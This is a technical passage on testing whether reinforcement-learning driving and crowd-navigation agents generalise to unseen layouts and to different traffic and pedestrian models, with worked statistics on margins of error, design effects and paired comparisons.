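Researchers have since used the towns in many ways. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes studies with predefined routes and no obstacles in Town 1, others with 100 or more vehicles in Town 3, and one with 30 vehicles and 50 pedestrians in Town 2. Results for "unseen towns" now range from very poor to almost perfect.

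*CORAL* (Saleem and Kim, 2026) trained an agent in Town 5 alone. On routes of 100 to 150 metres, the agent succeeded in 99% of episodes in Town 5 and between 68% and 98% in seven other towns. At every step it received the next ten waypoints of its route and its distance from the route's centre line. The streets were empty, so it could collide only with fixed objects.

Saleem and Kim acknowledge that this demanded little of the agent. A version trained without the laser scanner still succeeded in 98% of episodes in Town 5, so an agent could do well there without sensing obstacles. CORAL also drove through 35% of the red lights it met across the eight towns, and this did not count as failure. Its lowest score was 68% in Town 4, where it crashed in 25% of episodes. The researchers do not attribute the differences in score to the towns' structure, because they had no measure of how much the layouts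 differ. They also ran no reference agent in the other towns, so Town 4 may simply be harder.

Three agents trained in Town 2 among 20 cars, 20 pedestrians, 20 motorcycles and 20 bicycles. On new routes in Town 2, they succeeded 40%, 40% and 57% of the time. Their average success rates in Towns 1, 3, 4 and 5 were 14.3%, 6.8% and 5.8% respectively, so the agent with the highest success rate in Town 2 had the lowest in the other towns.

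Missing information can't easily explain these low scores, because the agents received the next 15 waypoints and an overhead picture drawn from the simulator's own data, with each kind of object in its own colour. Traffic explains much of the difficulty in Town 2, where they trained, since the same three agents succeeded 90%, 77% and 70% of the time on its empty streets. Running them on empty streets in the other towns would show how much of the remaining drop in success comes from layout. Town 2 is compact and has single-lane roads, so the highways of Town 4 were new to these agents.

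In *InDRiVE*, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) trained an agent in Town 1 and found only small gaps between its scores there and in Town 2. The agent first explored Town 1 with no reward for driving well. Instead, it earned a reward for reaching situations where several small networks made different predictions about what would happen next. After this stage, it completed 75.7% of test routes in Town 1 and 73.2% in Town 2. Brief further training in Town 1, with a reward for following lanes, raised the scores to 97.6% and 93.7%.

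The training method affected the gap as much as the change of town did. Two agents that explored with other kinds of curiosity reward lost 13 and 14 points in Town 2, while InDRiVE lost 2.5. An agent that trained on lane following from the start succeeded on every route in Town 1 and on 89% in Town 2. Part of the lane-following gaps may come from new routes, because InDRiVE's further training in Town 1 used the same four routes as the Town 1 test.

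InDRiVE received no directions, so Khanzada and Kwon present its success rate as a measure of basic driving and junction handling, not of navigation to a goal. Its only input was a forward view in which the simulator coloured objects by type. This view omits the textures that *CARLA* gave as one reason for poor results in Town 2, which may explain why the gaps in results between the same two towns were large in 2017 but small in 2025.

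### What "unseen town" leaves open

In another experiment, *Dreaming Across Towns*, Khanzada and Kwon (2026) trained a camera-based agent in Towns 5 and 6, chose checkpoints using only those towns, and tested the agent under the same protocol in two unseen towns. It succeeded in 36.6% of episodes in Town 3 and 85.6% in Town 4. Across five training runs, the uncertainty ranges were about ±6 points in Town 3 and ±2 points in Town 4, so random variation between runs does not explain the difference.

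CORAL scored 94% in Town 3 and 68% in Town 4, the reverse of the camera-based agent's order, so neither town is harder for every agent. Route guidance may partly explain the difference. Researchers often choose Town 3 for its tricky junctions, where CORAL had waypoints to follow and the camera-based agent had no directions. The choice of routes may also matter, because the camera-based agent drove only six in each town.

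The main differences between the four experiments are these:

| | CORAL | Agents in mixed traffic | InDRiVE | Camera-based agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training town | 5 | 2 | 1 | 5 and 6 |
| New towns | 1–4, 6, 7, 10 | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 2 | 3, 4 |
| View of the road | Laser distances | Overhead picture, coloured by kind of object | Forward view, coloured by kind of object | Camera image |
| Route guidance | Next 10 waypoints | Next 15 waypoints | None | None |
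| Other traffic | None | Cars, pedestrians, motorcycles, bicycles | 5 to 20 cars nearby | None |
| Test routes | Random | 10 fixed | 4 fixed per town | 6 fixed per town |
| Lane errors that end an episode | None | More than 3 m from the lane centre | Any crossing of a lane marking | 3 seconds in the wrong lane |
| Training runs | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Success in new towns | 68–98% | 5.8–14.3% (averages) | 73–95% | 37% and 86% |

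No two columns differ in only one respect, so the bottom row can't be used to rank the agents. The lane rules alone could change the order, since CORAL could drift over a lane marking and still succeed, whereas InDRiVE failed as soon as it touched one. On its own, a score of 80% in an unseen town is very weak evidence of how well an agent generalises.

The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion drawn from a single experiment. *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026) reports on a driving system whose control network trained only in Town 5, although its perception network had trained in every town. Its average route completion was 94.0% in Town 5, 94.4% in Town 2 and 84.3% in Town 1, which suggests nearly complete transfer. But its driving score, which reduces route completion for each collision and traffic offence, was only 23.2 out of 100 in Town 1. On longer routes in unseen towns, it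 covered 85.4% of the distance but scored 3.0 because of many collisions and red-light violations. A rival system covered only 12.7% but scored 6.0, largely because it stood still.

### Choosing towns for a test

Because towns differ so much, one held-out town is a weak test. With eight towns, a team can train eight agents, each on seven towns, and test each agent on the town it missed. This gives eight results for unseen towns, and the team can compare each one with how the seven agents that trained in that town score there. If an agent scores 60% in a town it has never seen and the other seven average 62% there on new routes, the town is probably hard for this kind of agent. If the other seven average 95%, the agent has a problem with unfamiliar layouts.

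If training eight times is impractical, an alternative is to train once, hold out two or three towns that differ in the road features named in the claim, and run a rule-based driver in all of the held-out towns. For a claim about city driving in general, one held-out town might have roundabouts like those in training, and another could have highway ramps, which are absent from training. Results should be reported separately for each town, along with the agent's inputs, its route guidance, the traffic and the exact rule for success.

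## Changing how pedestrians and other traffic behave

An agent can train in a thousand layouts and still meet only one kind of pedestrian, because the same program, the traffic model, controls the pedestrians in every layout. If those pedestrians always step aside, the agent can learn to drive straight at people. Testing the agent on a new map won't reveal this habit if the same program controls the pedestrians there too.

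### How simulated people and cars move

In ORCA (optimal reciprocal collision avoidance), each walker prefers a certain velocity, usually straight towards its goal. At every step it rules out the velocities that would lead to a collision and takes the remaining one closest to its preference. Sigal, Lin and Moon (2023), in *Improving Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Training Regimes for Social Robot Navigation*, write the velocities open to walker i as

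ORCAᵢ = D(0, vᵢ) ∩ ⋂ⱼ ORCAᵢ|ⱼ

D is the disc of all velocities up to the walker's preferred speed vᵢ. ORCAᵢ|ⱼ is the set of velocities with which walker i does its share to avoid walker j, and the intersection contains the velocities that work for every neighbour. If all walkers follow this rule, they avoid every collision that is mathematically avoidable. A robot among ORCA walkers can therefore learn to count on each of them promptly doing their share. Sigal and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot that headed straight for its goal, and stopped when anyone came too close, arrived sooner than ORCA-based agents.

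The social force model treats a walker as if forces were pushing and pulling on it:

Fᵢ = Fᵢ⁰ + Σⱼ Fᵢⱼ + Σ_B Fᵢ_B + Σₖ Fᵢₖ

The terms are a pull towards the goal, a push away from each other person j, a push away from each wall or other boundary B, and a pull towards each point of interest k. A robot can learn to clear its path by moving close to people, since the push then moves them out of the way.

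Pedestrians in either model may not react realistically to cars. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) changed how a car drove near simulated pedestrians, for example by making it yield. Social-force pedestrians reacted to 20% of these changes, and 22.5% of trials ended in a collision. With ORCA added, they reacted to 45% of the changes, and 10% of trials ended in a collision. A car trained among such pedestrians could learn that its driving has little effect on what they do.

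For cars, the most common rule is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). It sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the car ahead. Lin, Xie and Liu (2024), in *Autonomous Vehicle Decision and Control through Reinforcement Learning with Traffic Flow Randomization*, give it as

acceleration = a × [1 − (v / v₀)^δ − (s* / s)²]

s* = s₀ + max(0, v × T + v × Δv / (2√(ab)))

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its desired speed, s its gap to the car ahead and s* its desired gap. Δv is the car's speed minus that of the car ahead. The remaining symbols are parameters: a is the maximum acceleration, b the braking deceleration, s₀ the minimum gap and T the time gap, while δ controls how abruptly acceleration fades near the desired speed.

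Suppose an IDM car is travelling at 10 m/s with a desired speed of 15 m/s, and a = 1, b = 3, s₀ = 1, T = 1.5 and δ = 4. Its desired gap behind another car at the same speed is 16 metres. With a gap of 32 metres, it accelerates at about 0.55 m/s². If an agent cuts in 8 metres ahead at the same speed, the IDM car brakes at 3.2 m/s² every time, so the agent can learn that pushing into a gap is safe. IDM also responds only to the vehicle in front and leaves steering to a separate rule, which often just follows the lane. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces the IDM cars in a widely used benchmark with learned ones because these fixed rules make traffic rigid.

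Replayed traffic follows its recorded tracks whatever the agent does. If the same scene comes up often, an agent can memorise when each gap opens. Over many scenes, it can also learn that nobody ever responds to it, so edging forward will not make anyone give way.

Some traffic models, such as SMART, learn from recordings. SMART picks each car's next half-second of movement from a set of typical movements. *Driving is a Game* (2025) justifies using it on the grounds that a model trained on human driving can behave more like people than IDM does. SMART is probably weakest in situations missing from the recordings. If an agent stops in the middle of a roundabout, the cars around it may respond arbitrarily, and the agent may learn to exploit that response.

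In self-play, copies of the agent drive the other vehicles. The copies can learn conventions that work only with each other, such as always letting the car on the left go first.

### New draws from one model, and a new model

Running a traffic model with a new random seed changes which pedestrians and vehicles appear, where and when. They still react by the same rules, so an agent that exploits those rules keeps its score. Only switching to a different model tests for overfitting to the rules. Changing a model's settings, such as halving the distance at which IDM cars follow, is an intermediate test because it changes how the cars behave but keeps the same underlying model.

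Lin and colleagues compared all of these using an agent that controlled the acceleration of a car joining a main road. They trained it separately in three kinds of traffic. In the first, every car used IDM with the same settings. In the second, each car drew its own settings at random, such as a time gap between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds. In the third, a simulator called LimSim made each nearby car plan a smooth path several seconds ahead. The table gives success rates over 1,000 test episodes.

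| Tested in | Trained in fixed IDM | Trained in varied IDM | Trained in LimSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed IDM | 98.5% | 91.6% | 76.4% |
| Varied IDM | 56.0% | 99.3% | 66.7% |
| LimSim | 95.2% | 98.2% | 97.5% |

The first agent scored 98.5% on new draws of fixed IDM traffic but failed in almost half the episodes once the settings varied. The agent trained in varied traffic scored 99.3%, so that traffic is not too hard in itself. Holding out LimSim alone would also have missed the first agent's problem, because the change of model lowered its score by only 3 points. A held-out model is a strong test only if it behaves differently in ways that matter to the agent.

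The agent trained in varied IDM traffic did as well in LimSim as the agent trained there. This is good evidence that it did not depend on the IDM formula. Its 91.6% in fixed traffic is odd, because the fixed car-following settings lie in the middle of the ranges it trained on. Perhaps a stream of identical cars was unfamiliar. Lin and colleagues do not report the spread between training runs, so chance may also have contributed. LimSim is the most realistic of the three, yet training in it gave the worst result in fixed traffic.

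Varying speed mattered most. When the researchers varied every setting except top speed, success in fully varied traffic was 65.0%, not far above the 56.0% with no variation.

A second task, on a two-lane freeway, shows why such a test should vary traffic density. The agent trained in fixed IDM traffic succeeded in 98.9% of LimSim episodes at its training density, but in 66.5% when cars entered the road about 40% more often. The agent trained in varied traffic stayed at 99.9%.

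### What replayed traffic can and can't test

Replay is the easiest way to include road users who never give way. Fu, Gulino and colleagues (2023), in *Waymax*, trained one kind of reinforcement-learning agent among IDM cars and another among replayed cars, then tested both in both. These are the shares of episodes with a collision, averaged over three training runs:

| Trained among | Tested among IDM cars | Tested among replayed cars |
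|---|---|---|
| IDM cars | 6.5% | 25.2% |
| Replayed cars | 4.9% | 8.7% |

Replayed traffic is somewhat harder, since the second agent also collided more often there. But its collision rate was only 8.7%, so most of the first agent's 25.2% was avoidable. Fu and colleagues think the first agent had little reason to learn to avoid collisions, because IDM cars stop for it. Even when tested among IDM cars, which it had trained with, the first agent did no better than the second.

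In replayed traffic, if the agent drives a little more slowly than the recorded car did, the car behind can run into it even though neither made a mistake. Li and colleagues measured how often this happens, using four existing driving systems that had learned from recorded human driving. They ran the same 656 episodes twice, first with replayed traffic and then with cars that keep to their recorded paths but brake, following the IDM rule, when something blocks them. With the braking cars, collisions that were not the tested system's fault fell from 195 to 9, while those that were its fault went from 113 to 139, a change within the range of chance. The four systems ranked in the same order in both kinds of traffic, so replay may be adequate for comparing systems even where its raw collision rate is misleading.

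When test traffic is reactive, a poor result might come from the agent or from the traffic model. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* trains among reactive vehicles, but its 2026 evaluation protocol avoids this ambiguity by testing on replay, which is the same for every agent. The choice of traffic can greatly affect results. When Li and colleagues swapped their traffic for a few IDM cars, about half the episodes changed from collision to no collision or the reverse, compared with 5% to 6% when they reran the same traffic. The swap also thinned out the traffic, so the change of model accounts for only part of this difference. A tester who can run both kinds of traffic should use both, and count collisions that were the agent's fault separately from the rest.

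### BehaviorBench: a self-play agent among strangers

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš et al., May 2026) introduced BehaviorBench, the most thorough test so far of whether a driving agent has overfitted to its traffic. The benchmark uses 1,000 recorded street scenes with a lot of interaction, such as merges, blocked lanes and turns across traffic. The agent under test drives one car, and a traffic model drives the others. BehaviorBench runs the same scenes with each traffic model, so the layout and route do not change.

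A scene scores zero if the agent causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Otherwise the score is

0.2 × comfort + 0.5 × lane alignment + 0.3 × lane centring

with each part between 0 and 1. The benchmark reports the average over all scenes, multiplied by 100. A score of 59 is therefore not a 59% success rate, since an agent can arrive every time and lose points for jerky driving.

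The main agent learned by self-play, with rewards only for reaching goals, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. The researchers compared it with PDM, a rule-based planner that predicts other cars will keep their current velocity, generates 15 possible plans at different speeds and chooses the best. PDM can serve as a reference because it did not train on any of this traffic. The "cautious" traffic in the table comes from a second self-play policy, whose cars drive slowly and keep long gaps.

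| Other cars | Self-play agent, score | PDM, score | Self-play agent, collisions it caused | PDM, collisions it caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the self-play agent | 59.5 | 29.2 | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| SMART | 47.2 | 30.4 | 4.6% | 1.0% |
| IDM | 45.1 | 24.1 | 4.0% | 1.7% |
| Cautious | 40.1 | 8.4 | 5.1% | 6.9% |
| Replayed drivers | 37.1 | 20.7 | 21.2% | 3.1% |

The self-play scores are averages over three training runs, while the collision rates appear to come from one.

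Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that self-play agents overfit to the partners they train with. How strongly the scores support this depends on whether the agent's loss is compared with PDM's in points or as a percentage. The self-play agent scored 22.4 points lower among replayed drivers than among other self-play agents. PDM lost 8.5 points on the same change, which suggests that about 14 of the 22 points came from overfitting. But PDM started from a much lower score, so it lost 29% of its score, compared with 38% for the self-play agent. If harder traffic lowers every driver's score by the same percentage, overfitting explains only about 5 points.

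The results in SMART traffic are clearer. The self-play agent scored 12 points lower there than among the self-play cars, but PDM scored slightly higher, so the agent's drop is hard to explain by saying SMART traffic is more difficult in general. The results in cautious traffic are inconclusive. PDM lost more points than the self-play agent, largely because it cannot change lanes and gets stuck behind slow cars, so its score reflects that weakness more than the difficulty of the traffic.

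Collision rates support the same conclusion as the SMART results. The self-play agent caused eight times as many collisions among IDM cars as among its copies, while PDM's rate only doubled. That comparison favors PDM, though, because PDM reached its goal in fewer than a third of the scenes, and a car that makes less progress has fewer chances to hit anything. A hybrid of the two planners is a better comparison. Among replayed drivers, it reached its goal in 70% of scenes and caused collisions in 11.5%, while the self-play agent reached its goal in 64% and caused collisions in 21.2%. So a driver could avoid about half of the self-play agent's collisions without reaching its goal less often.

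Overfitting barely shows in ordinary traffic. On another 1,000 scenes, drawn at random, the self-play agent scored 64.6 among self-play cars and PDM scored 67.1. Among replayed drivers, their scores fell by similar amounts, 11.2 and 10.2 points, so harder traffic could explain nearly all of the self-play agent's drop. A benchmark of routine driving would not have revealed the overfitting found in the interactive scenes.

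Longer training did not help. The researchers tested saved versions of the agent at intervals over 100 billion agent steps (one step by one car is one agent step). In the interactive scenes, the agent's collision rate was near zero throughout when the other cars were run by the same kind of agent. Among IDM cars, the rate was about ten times higher and did not improve steadily. A more detailed reward, which also covered comfort and lane keeping, widened the gap. More variety in training looks more promising than more steps. In the 2026 self-play study that used 10 to 50,000 scenes, collisions among replayed drivers fell as scenes were added. GigaFlow, a much larger self-play system, varies driving styles by giving its cars different reward weights.

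BehaviorBench does not test how an agent deals with pedestrians. Its pedestrians and cyclists replay recorded movements, whichever model drives the cars, so they never react to the agent. Its fault rule also counts every collision with them as the agent's fault, even if a pedestrian walks into the side of its car.

### Pedestrians who follow different rules

Most learned robot policies have been trained and tested among pedestrians simulated with a single model. For example, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues varied the number of ORCA pedestrians between tests of their corridor policies, but used no other pedestrian model.

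Sigal and colleagues trained three existing kinds of crowd-navigation agent, CADRL, LSTM-RL and SARL. In the standard training, five ORCA walkers cross a circle with a 4-metre radius. The researchers added social-force walkers, a second phase in which ten walkers cross a square, or both. They then tested every agent in four larger or denser crossings with both kinds of walker. The table gives success rates over 200 episodes.

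| Training | CADRL | LSTM-RL | SARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, ORCA only | 73% | 56% | 83% |
| Circle, ORCA and social force | 73% | 61% | 84% |
| Circle then square, ORCA only | 77% | 25% | 80% |
| Circle then square, with social force added in the square | 74% | 49% | 95% |

Mixing the pedestrian models made little difference by itself. It clearly helped SARL only when combined with the second phase, when SARL's collision rate also fell from 17% to 4%. Sigal and colleagues suggest that SARL could use the extra variety because its network also accounts for how pedestrians affect one another. Each cell apparently comes from one trained network, so luck may explain some of the differences.

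They also tried switching at random between circle and square in every episode. This generally did worse, though they give no figures. The finding is about where people walk, so it isn't evidence against mixing the models that control pedestrians. It does suggest that a team that randomises everything from the first episode should also try adding variety in stages.

The 95% is weaker evidence of generalisation than it looks. The agents trained with both pedestrian models met larger or denser crowds in the test, but no new pedestrian model. For the agents trained with ORCA alone, the pedestrian model and the crowd changed together, so we can't separate the two effects. The same problem applies to a robot that itself followed ORCA, which was almost perfect among five ORCA walkers but succeeded in 36% of the harder tests. Sigal and colleagues attribute the drop to the walkers who no longer followed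 ORCA. If they are right, a planner can be overfitted to a traffic model by design, without any training, and is then a poor reference agent for that test. Testing the small circle with mixed walkers and the large crossings with ORCA walkers only would have separated the effect of the pedestrian model from that of the crowd.

ORCA and social force also leave out much of what people do at a kerb. In September 2026, Wang, Ebel and colleagues released a pedestrian model that covers more of this behaviour, described in *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*. The simulated pedestrian runs in CARLA and is itself a reinforcement-learning agent. Every 0.3 seconds it chooses to stop, walk, run or step back. It observes only the two nearest approaching vehicles in each lane, with some error in their distance, and takes about a third of a second to change its movement. It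 earns 40 points for crossing and loses 120 for being hit, with smaller penalties for delay, near misses and running.

With these limits and rewards, the pedestrian learned to hesitate, to accept smaller gaps after a long wait, to turn back halfway and to cross a wide road lane by lane. It did most of these more often in dense traffic, as people do. Vehicles hit it in 7.5% of 10,000 episodes, compared with 23.3% for CARLA's own pedestrian in the same traffic. Both rates are far higher than on real roads.

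This model would make a good held-out pedestrian for an agent trained with CARLA's own pedestrians, because it can start to cross and then retreat, which is a real test of a driver. Wang and colleagues have not yet tested a learned driving agent against it. The model may itself have overfitted to drivers who don't give way, because it trained among CARLA cars that were set not to yield to pedestrians. It also covers only marked crossings, simulates one pedestrian at a time and ignores traffic lights.

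### Running the test

The tester should hold out at least one traffic model that works on a different principle from those used in training. If the agent trained among ORCA walkers, a social-force model is a fair choice, and a model learned from recordings is probably better. The tester should also vary yielding, speed and attention within each model. The values below are only examples for a delivery robot.

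| Factor | In training | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian model | ORCA and social force | A model learned from recordings |
| Share of people who give way | 50% to 100% | 0% to 25% |
| Speed | 0.8 to 1.5 m/s | 2.5 to 3 m/s |
| Time taken to notice the robot | Up to 0.5 seconds | 2 seconds, or never |

These factors are easy to add to most models. A walker that receives the robot's position two seconds late behaves like somebody looking at a phone. A walker whose list of neighbours omits the robot never reacts to it, but still avoids other people. Every test should include some walkers of this second kind, because a robot that relies on people moving aside can appear faultless without them. But if every walker ignores the robot, the test will favour one that never relies on cooperation and waits indefinitely at a busy door.

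Before using a traffic model, the tester should check that its pedestrians react when they ought to. Li and colleagues did this by having a car yield, hold its speed, or drive where it could not affect the pedestrian. One scripted pedestrian failed two of these checks. It never set off earlier when the car yielded, and it set off even in response to a car on a parallel road. The tester should also check that each of the model's settings has its intended effect. When Distelzweig and colleagues changed their traffic policy's settings one at a time, most did, but the one for lane alignment did almost nothing. A team that varied only that setting would have believed its traffic was diverse when it was nearly all the same.

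All the tests should use the same layouts, routes, starting positions and number of people, so that only behaviour changes. A further test can combine new behaviour with a denser crowd, which is where the freeway agent failed. If there are two or more traffic models, it is worth training an agent in each and testing every agent in all of them, as in the tables above.

At least two reference agents should run in every kind of traffic, because one may have a weakness that a particular traffic model exposes. When people never react to the robot, some collisions are unavoidable, such as with a runner in a corridor too narrow to pass. A planner given everyone's path in advance can identify these cases, provided that the people ignore the robot.

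The report should give successes, time-outs and collisions for each traffic model, and count collisions the agent caused separately from those in which somebody ran into it while it stood still. The rule for assigning fault has to be fixed before testing. As with layouts, a traffic model no longer counts as held out once the developers have changed the agent in response to results with that model.

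## How many layouts, episodes and training runs are enough

A success rate is an estimate, and a second test of the same kind would give a somewhat different number. The error has three main sources:

- the episodes, because an agent that succeeds 80% of the time in a layout will rarely succeed in exactly 80 of 100 attempts there;
- the layouts, because another draw of held-out layouts might be easier or harder;
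- the training runs, because training again from a new random seed produces a different network.

Extra episodes reduce only the first error. Running ten thousand episodes in one building measures very precisely how one network drives there, but gives almost no information about how it would drive in another building or how another network would drive. A company that will install one trained network in many buildings therefore needs to test it in many layouts, though one training run may be enough. A researcher who claims that a training method reduces overfitting needs both many layouts and several training runs.

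### What "plus or minus" usually describes

In reinforcement-learning papers, the figure after the ± usually measures how much results vary between training runs. Xu and colleagues, for example, report an average of 65% ± 4 over three runs for their plain agent trained on 50 courses. All three networks drove the same 50 test courses, so the ±4 doesn't account for the possibility that another 50 would have been easier or harder.

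Papers that test a single network more often report the uncertainty from running a limited number of episodes. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026), a study of robot control, pools the successes and failures on a task, draws the same number of outcomes from the pool with replacement 10,000 times, and uses the spread of the resulting success rates as its error estimate. Neither kind of estimate includes the uncertainty from the choice of layouts, which is often the largest source of error in a claim about unseen places.

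The ± can also be a standard deviation or a 95% confidence interval. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) explains the difference. A standard deviation describes how much individual runs vary, and it settles at a fixed value as runs are added. A 95% interval describes the uncertainty in their average, and it keeps shrinking. (If researchers repeated an experiment many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true value.)

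### Error from the number of episodes

For a success rate p over n independent attempts, the usual 95% margin is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If one network tries each of 50 test courses once and succeeds on 65%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 50) = 0.13. Its true success rate on courses of this kind is plausibly between 52% and 78%.

This formula is unreliable for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. After three successes in three trials, it gives 100% ± 0. An exact method sets the lower limit of the 95% interval at the success rate p that would produce three successes in a row only 2.5% of the time. Solving p³ = 0.025 gives a limit of about 29%. Each score of three out of three in Xu and colleagues' physical trials is therefore compatible with a robot that usually fails in that place.

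The Wilson interval is a common compromise:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

*LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists the 95% Wilson interval for every possible result of ten trials. Eight successes give a range of 49% to 94%, and ten give 72% to 100%. For three successes in three trials, the lower bound is 44% with the Wilson method but 29% with the Clopper-Pearson method, so a team with very few trials should choose its method before it sees the results.

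*RoboLab* (2026), a benchmark for general-purpose robots, gives a margin of error of about 30 percentage points with 10 episodes per task and 10 points with 100, for success rates near 50%. Comparing two agents takes more trials because both scores contain error. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of research on robot hands, cites an example in which one policy scored 18 points higher than another over 20 trials each, but still had more than a one-in-ten chance of being the worse policy.

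### Several episodes in the same layout

Episodes in the same layout are not independent. If a narrow door stops the robot once, it will probably stop it again. The design effect measures how much this inflates the variance of the success rate:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of episodes per layout, and r is the correlation between the outcomes of two episodes in the same layout. If r is 0, the layout makes no difference, and if r is 1, the agent always succeeds in some layouts and always fails in the others, so a second episode in the same layout adds no information. Dividing the total number of episodes by the design effect gives the number of independent episodes that would be equally informative.

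Suppose an agent succeeds in 81% of 1,000 held-out episodes and r is 0.2. The true success rates in individual layouts then have a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points.

| Held-out layouts | Episodes in each | Design effect | Equivalent independent episodes | Margin on the 81% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 20.8 | 48 | 11 points |
| 50 | 20 | 4.8 | 208 | 5 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1.8 | 556 | 3 points |
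| 1,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 1,000 | 2 points |

With 10 layouts, the margin of error would be 12 points with 20 episodes in each layout and still 11 points with a million.

A tester can estimate r from a pilot test. Saleem and Kim ran 100 episodes in each of seven unseen CARLA towns. Success rates ranged from 68% to 98%, with a mean of 87% and a variance of 0.0127. Chance differences between episodes account for about 0.0010 of that variance. Dividing the remaining 0.0117 by p(1 − p), which is 0.111, gives an r of about 0.11. The margin on the 87% average is about 10 points if the tester treats the seven towns as the sample, compared with 2.5 points if they treat the 700 episodes as independent.

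An estimate of r from so few towns is rough. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for applied researchers, says that r is rarely known precisely and recommends treating the number of independent units as the main sample size, so for a claim about new buildings, the main sample size is the number of buildings.

The value of r also depends on the measure. In *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), 1,000 clustered observations estimated the median about as precisely as 217 independent ones would, but estimated the 95th percentile about as precisely as 621 would. A navigation team should therefore estimate r separately for successes and for collisions.

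When agents keep their memory between episodes, what happens in one episode can affect the next, so the episodes may not be independent. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) describes a similar problem with factory robots, where each job starts from the state the last one left. It recommends treating each whole sequence of jobs as one observation or modelling the dependence explicitly, and warns that the standard corrections can be unreliable with few sequences.

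### A constructed evaluation

The figures below are invented. One trained network completes 1,000 episodes in each of five tests. All but the first use new routes.

| Test | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Trained routes, training layouts | 95% |
| New routes, training layouts | 93% |
| New routes, held-out layouts | 81% |
| New routes, training layouts, new pedestrian model | 84% |
| New routes, held-out layouts, new pedestrian model | 62% |

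The right baseline for the layout and pedestrian effects is 93%, because that test also uses new routes. New layouts lower the score by 93 − 81 = 12 points, and the new pedestrian model lowers it by 93 − 84 = 9. If the two effects added up, the agent would score 93 − 12 − 9 = 72% with both changes. It scored 62%, so combining them lowers the score by a further 10 points.

The margin on a difference between two separate tests is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. The next table assumes that r is 0.2 everywhere, that the tests in training layouts use 200 layouts with five episodes each, and that every test draws its layouts separately.

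| Effect | Size | Margin with 10 held-out layouts | Margin with 50 held-out layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| New routes | 2 points | 3 | 3 |
| New layouts | 12 points | 11 | 6 |
| New pedestrian model | 9 points | 4 | 4 |
| Extra fall with both changes | 10 points | 18 | 9 |

The pedestrian effect holds with either number of held-out layouts, because the agent encountered the new pedestrians in training layouts. However, the effect was measured with only one new pedestrian model, and another might have caused no drop or a drop of 30 points.

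With 50 held-out layouts, the plausible range for the layout effect is a fall of 6 to 18 points. That excludes zero but doesn't establish that the true fall is at least 10 points, and the agent's fall still has to be compared with that of a reference agent. With 10 layouts, the range includes zero. The correct multiplier for so few layouts is 2.26, from the t-distribution, which gives a margin of error of 13 points. Using 1.96 instead would make the range appear to exclude zero by a single point.

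The 2-point drop on new routes could be due to chance. The extra drop when both changes are made could also be due to chance if there are only 10 held-out layouts, and with 50 it barely exceeds its margin of error. A better design can reduce that error without adding episodes.

### Running the same cases under both conditions

In a paired test, the agent meets the same layouts, routes and starting positions under both conditions. A hard layout then lowers both scores, and most of its effect cancels when the tester subtracts one from the other. The tester computes the fall separately in each layout and uses

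margin = 1.96 × s / √L

where s is the standard deviation of the falls and L is the number of layouts.

In the constructed evaluation, the new pedestrian model lowers the score in held-out layouts by 81 − 62 = 19 points. If the two tests use different layouts, the margin on that fall is 18 points with 10 layouts per test and 8 with 50. Now suppose that both tests use the same layouts and that the true fall varies from layout to layout with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 10 layouts and 100 episodes in each, chance differences between episodes raise s to about 11.5 points, and the margin is 7 points. With 50 layouts and 20 episodes in each, they raise s to about 16 points, and the margin is 4 points.

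The margin of error on the extra 10-point fall also shrinks. With 10 layouts, it drops from 18 points to 8 (9 with the correct multiplier), and with 50, it drops from 9 to 6. With 50 shared layouts, it is reasonably safe to conclude that the two changes are worse together.

When each case produces one success or failure under each condition, the tester can also use McNemar's test. Suppose the 1,000 cases behind the 93% and 84% are the same and come out like this:

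| | Success with new pedestrians | Failure with new pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Success with old pedestrians | 820 | 110 |
| Failure with old pedestrians | 20 | 50 |

Only the 130 cases with different outcomes affect the comparison. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026), which compares robot teams this way, notes that a case in which both policies succeed or both fail contributes zero to the difference. McNemar's test gives the probability that a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 110 to 20, which is close to zero. The test assumes independent cases, so when there are many cases per layout, it is safer to base the comparison on the average fall in each layout.

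Each score has a 13-point margin of error, but Xu and colleagues' comparisons between policies are probably more reliable than that because they ran every policy on the same 50 courses. Gerstenecker and colleagues reduce error in the same way by using pairs of altered and unaltered driving routes.

Pairing works only if the simulator repeats the same case. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) recommends separate random seeds for the agent and the environment. If both draw from one stream of random numbers, a change to the network can also change the starting position.

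Conditions can drift between tests on a physical robot. *Mulligan* (2026), a study of robots that learn on real hardware, cites a policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 trials, then in none of 8 from the same starting conditions after an unrelated change to the lab. The study therefore compares policies by alternating between them within a single session.

Training and held-out layouts are different places, so a tester can't pair them. The home-advantage formula used for the scanned buildings avoids this problem, but it requires training agents on both sets of layouts.

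A small test can miss a real fall in performance, so finding no significant fall does not show that an agent has not overfitted. *Minimum Sufficient Communication* sets a tolerance in advance and accepts a policy only if the lower bound on its difference from the reference is no lower than −5 points. A navigation team could apply the same rule to the fall in performance on held-out layouts.

### Variation between training runs

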